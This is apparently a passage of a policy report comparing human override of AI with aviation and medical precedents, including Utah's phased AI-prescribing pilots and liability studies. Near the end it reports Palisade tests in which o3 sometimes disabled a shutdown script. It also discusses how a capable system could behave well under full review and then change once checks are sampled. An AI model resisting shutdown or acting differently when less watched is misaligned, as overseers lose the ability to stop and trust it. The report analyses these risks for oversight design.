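| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full |
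| 2B | Shares decisions and tasks with the user | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | Not applicable |

At both versions of Level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every decision. For example, a pilot could abandon a landing even if the AI had decided to continue. At Level 3A, the user can override the AI only where safety requires it. Someone supervising a fleet of drones, for instance, could end one drone's flight after an alert. Airbus's stall protection does not use machine learning, so the scale does not cover it, but it would not meet the condition for Level 2. EASA therefore asks for more human authority over AI than pilots have over some conventional software.

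That caution makes sense while regulators have little experience with machine learning. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in the two most critical classes of software. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to Level 3, where the human may be far away or absent. In September, EASA (2026) told other aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggested they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, a question Boeing never properly answered about MCAS.

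### Authority earned by record in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement that gives an AI more authority as its record grows. The state can temporarily waive some rules for companies that test AI under supervision. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complex cases to a doctor.

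The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of doctors' oversight of AI prescription renewals. First, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Next, a doctor reviews each one soon after the AI issues it. Finally, doctors check only a random sample. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that.

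A Utah pilot program that began in October lets AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

These numbers are so small that an AI that made no harmful errors in 250 renewals could still have a true error rate as high as about one in 83. After 100 patients, it could be one in 33. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it is weak evidence that the AI is safe to use for a heart drug that thousands of people take. The later sampling would also miss some rare errors. If ten of 10,000 renewals were harmful and doctors checked a random tenth, they would have about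 a 35% chance of missing all ten.

Doctronic must also report how often its doctors agree with the AI. Doctors who see the AI's decision first may agree because of automation bias, so a high rate wouldn't necessarily show that the AI was right. The state would learn more if some doctors decided without seeing the AI's decision.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, partly because they feared the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This review answers the objection for the first phase but not for the third. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase. The state had received no reports of serious harm and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic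 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

According to Drug Topics (2026), Doctronic accepts that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. Making the company liable is sensible because the company can improve the system. But a Doctronic physician will be listed as the prescriber even when the AI decides alone, which gives the physician the kind of responsibility without control that Billings objected to.

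### When overriding is legally dangerous

A doctor can have the right to reject an AI's finding and still be afraid to use that right. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, one about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain and one about a radiologist who missed lung cancer. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) and *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) give these figures for the brain bleed.

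| What the jurors heard | Share siding with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors who heard about the AI's error rate were more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it.

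The radiologist was wrong in every version of the case, as is usual in a lawsuit, so the study leaves out correct overrides, which are the majority. Suppose 19 of every 20 findings the AI flags are false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses all 20 is right 19 times, but the 19 healthy patients have no reason to sue, and their cases won't help the radiologist in court against the twentieth. Ordering another scan for all 20 is legally safer. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors would keep the right to override the AI but have a strong reason not to use it.

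Real trials may turn out differently, because jurors would hear expert witnesses, and few courts have ruled on such cases. But other research suggests the same incentive. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes a survey experiment with 2,000 US adults that found doctors who follow an AI's advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than they think.

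Jurors' judgments also depend on when the radiologist reads the scan. In a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, 75% found the radiologist at fault for missing a bleed when the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. A separate first reading may reduce automation bias, so the legally safer practice could also be better medicine, but it takes up time that hospitals hoped AI would save.

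In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure would probably help doctors who override the AI, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the error rate. The shield might not help them if it covers only harm caused by the AI, because it would protect a doctor who follows wrong advice but not one who rejects correct advice, which is what the mock jurors punished. It could then make doctors even less willing to override.

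### Veto, division of work or proof

The most common proposal is to keep a human veto over each decision. Supporters argue that a clinician can notice facts the system lacks and owes a duty to the individual patient that a good average result does not fulfill. The Utah board made this kind of objection. But people who can veto a more accurate machine will often overrule it when it is right.

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who study medical AI, propose giving doctors and AI separate roles instead. In *Beyond Assistance*, a 2025 article in *Radiology*, they argue that doctors working alongside AI tend to either neglect its advice or rely on it too much, and that clearer boundaries would avoid both. The AI could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan, or the radiologist could interpret it first and let the AI draft the report. Or a hospital could divide the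 cases, giving some to the AI alone and the more difficult ones to radiologists.

Dividing cases between doctors and the AI is similar to what Agarwal and colleagues proposed, and it has the same drawback, which is that no doctor checks the AI's cases. The AI's errors are easier to find in breast screening, where missed cancers eventually appear, than in work where nobody follows up.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the job the policies assign them. Green thinks the requirement can then do harm by legitimising a flawed system, because an agency can point to the human in charge and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. He would make agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public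 review.

MCAS illustrates the problem because Boeing's reliance on pilots as the safeguard helped justify using a single sensor. Green's remedy resembles the studies the FDA required of Sedasys, and in both cases strict conditions can keep useful machines out of service. That drawback is usually acceptable for a system that can kill people, but an agency should also count the errors that people make without the machine.

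### What developers tell their assistants

AI companies have written rules for what a general-purpose assistant should do when a user rejects its advice. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, gives the example of a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should then fix the bug the programmer's way. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to note briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, and to respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern.

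In this report's terms, both companies use soft limits for ordinary advice and hard limits that no user can override, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. A business that builds a product on the assistant can add intermediate limits by restricting what its users may change, so a hospital's staff might have less authority over the same model than a private user.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in how their models are supposed to reach a decision. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them, while Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment and lets it decline work it thinks is wrong. Under either approach, a user who is refused can still act without the assistant, an option that an Airbus pilot at the stall limit does not have.

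### Open-ended work and changing models

The precedents are most useful when a machine has a narrow job. A wing stalls at a measurable angle, and an infusion pump compares one number with another. Many people now use AI for broader work, such as planning a project or writing software. When they disagree with it, there may be no single right answer, and nobody may ever find out whose choice was better. If a company cannot tell whose choice was better, it cannot count false or missed overrides.

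An AI agent carrying out a long task by itself also takes many steps that the user never sees. If it makes 200 decisions and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it still has about an 18% chance of making at least one error. The user has to find that error in the finished work, like the operators Bainbridge described, who could judge only whether the results looked acceptable. Utah avoided much of this problem by restricting its pilot programs to prescription renewals and acne creams, where doctors can check each decision.

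AI companies also often replace their models within months, whereas a pilot may fly with much the same control laws for years. An update can introduce new errors while removing the ones users have learned to spot. Insulin users came to trust their algorithm by watching thousands of its decisions, and that experience would be a poor guide to a different algorithm. EASA's 2024 guidance avoids this difficulty by covering only models that stay frozen after approval.

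A prescribing record likewise applies only to the model version that produced it. If Doctronic changed its model after 250 reviewed renewals, the new one might be better on average and still make dangerous errors with a drug the old one handled well. A short return to full review after each major change would be a reasonable precaution. Utah could require this, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state impose further safeguards.

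### Advisers that persuade and systems with their own aims

A pilot can check a faulty display against a standby instrument without having to weigh arguments for the faulty reading. A language model can give reasons, cite sources and answer objections, and it may be just as fluent when it is wrong. An apparently supportive citation led physicians to accept many more of a model's wrong answers.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4, now long out of date, could out-argue people in online debates. When it had a few personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that did not end in a tie.

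The FDA's test of whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation is weaker when the software itself supplies the account of its reasoning, as it often does. The FDA partly addresses this by recommending that software identify its inputs and published sources, which a clinician can check elsewhere. A second AI could also provide an independent check, but if trained on similar data, it may make the same mistake, just as two frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321 gave the same false reading.

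The comparison with aviation and medicine is weakest for a system that might act against its operator. In tests that the research group Palisade published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial. o3 may simply have learned to put finishing its tasks above everything else, but the reason makes little difference to an operator who needs to stop it.

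An AI's record may not justify giving it more authority if it behaves differently when checked less. Utah's phases depend on the AI behaving the same when doctors check a tenth of its decisions as when they check them all. That is a fair assumption about a faulty sensor, and probably about a narrow prescribing tool. But a more capable system with some reason to behave differently could pass the first phase and change its behavior in the third. Random checks would help only if the system could not predict them and misbehaved often enough for a sample to catch it.

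The off switch also has to be outside the system's control. The MAX's cutout switches worked because they cut power to the trim motor, whatever the software commanded, but the developers' rules for their assistants work only if training has made the model follow them. Aircraft engineers have dealt with software that was wrong, but not with software that might try to keep its authority, so their experience offers little help in testing for that.
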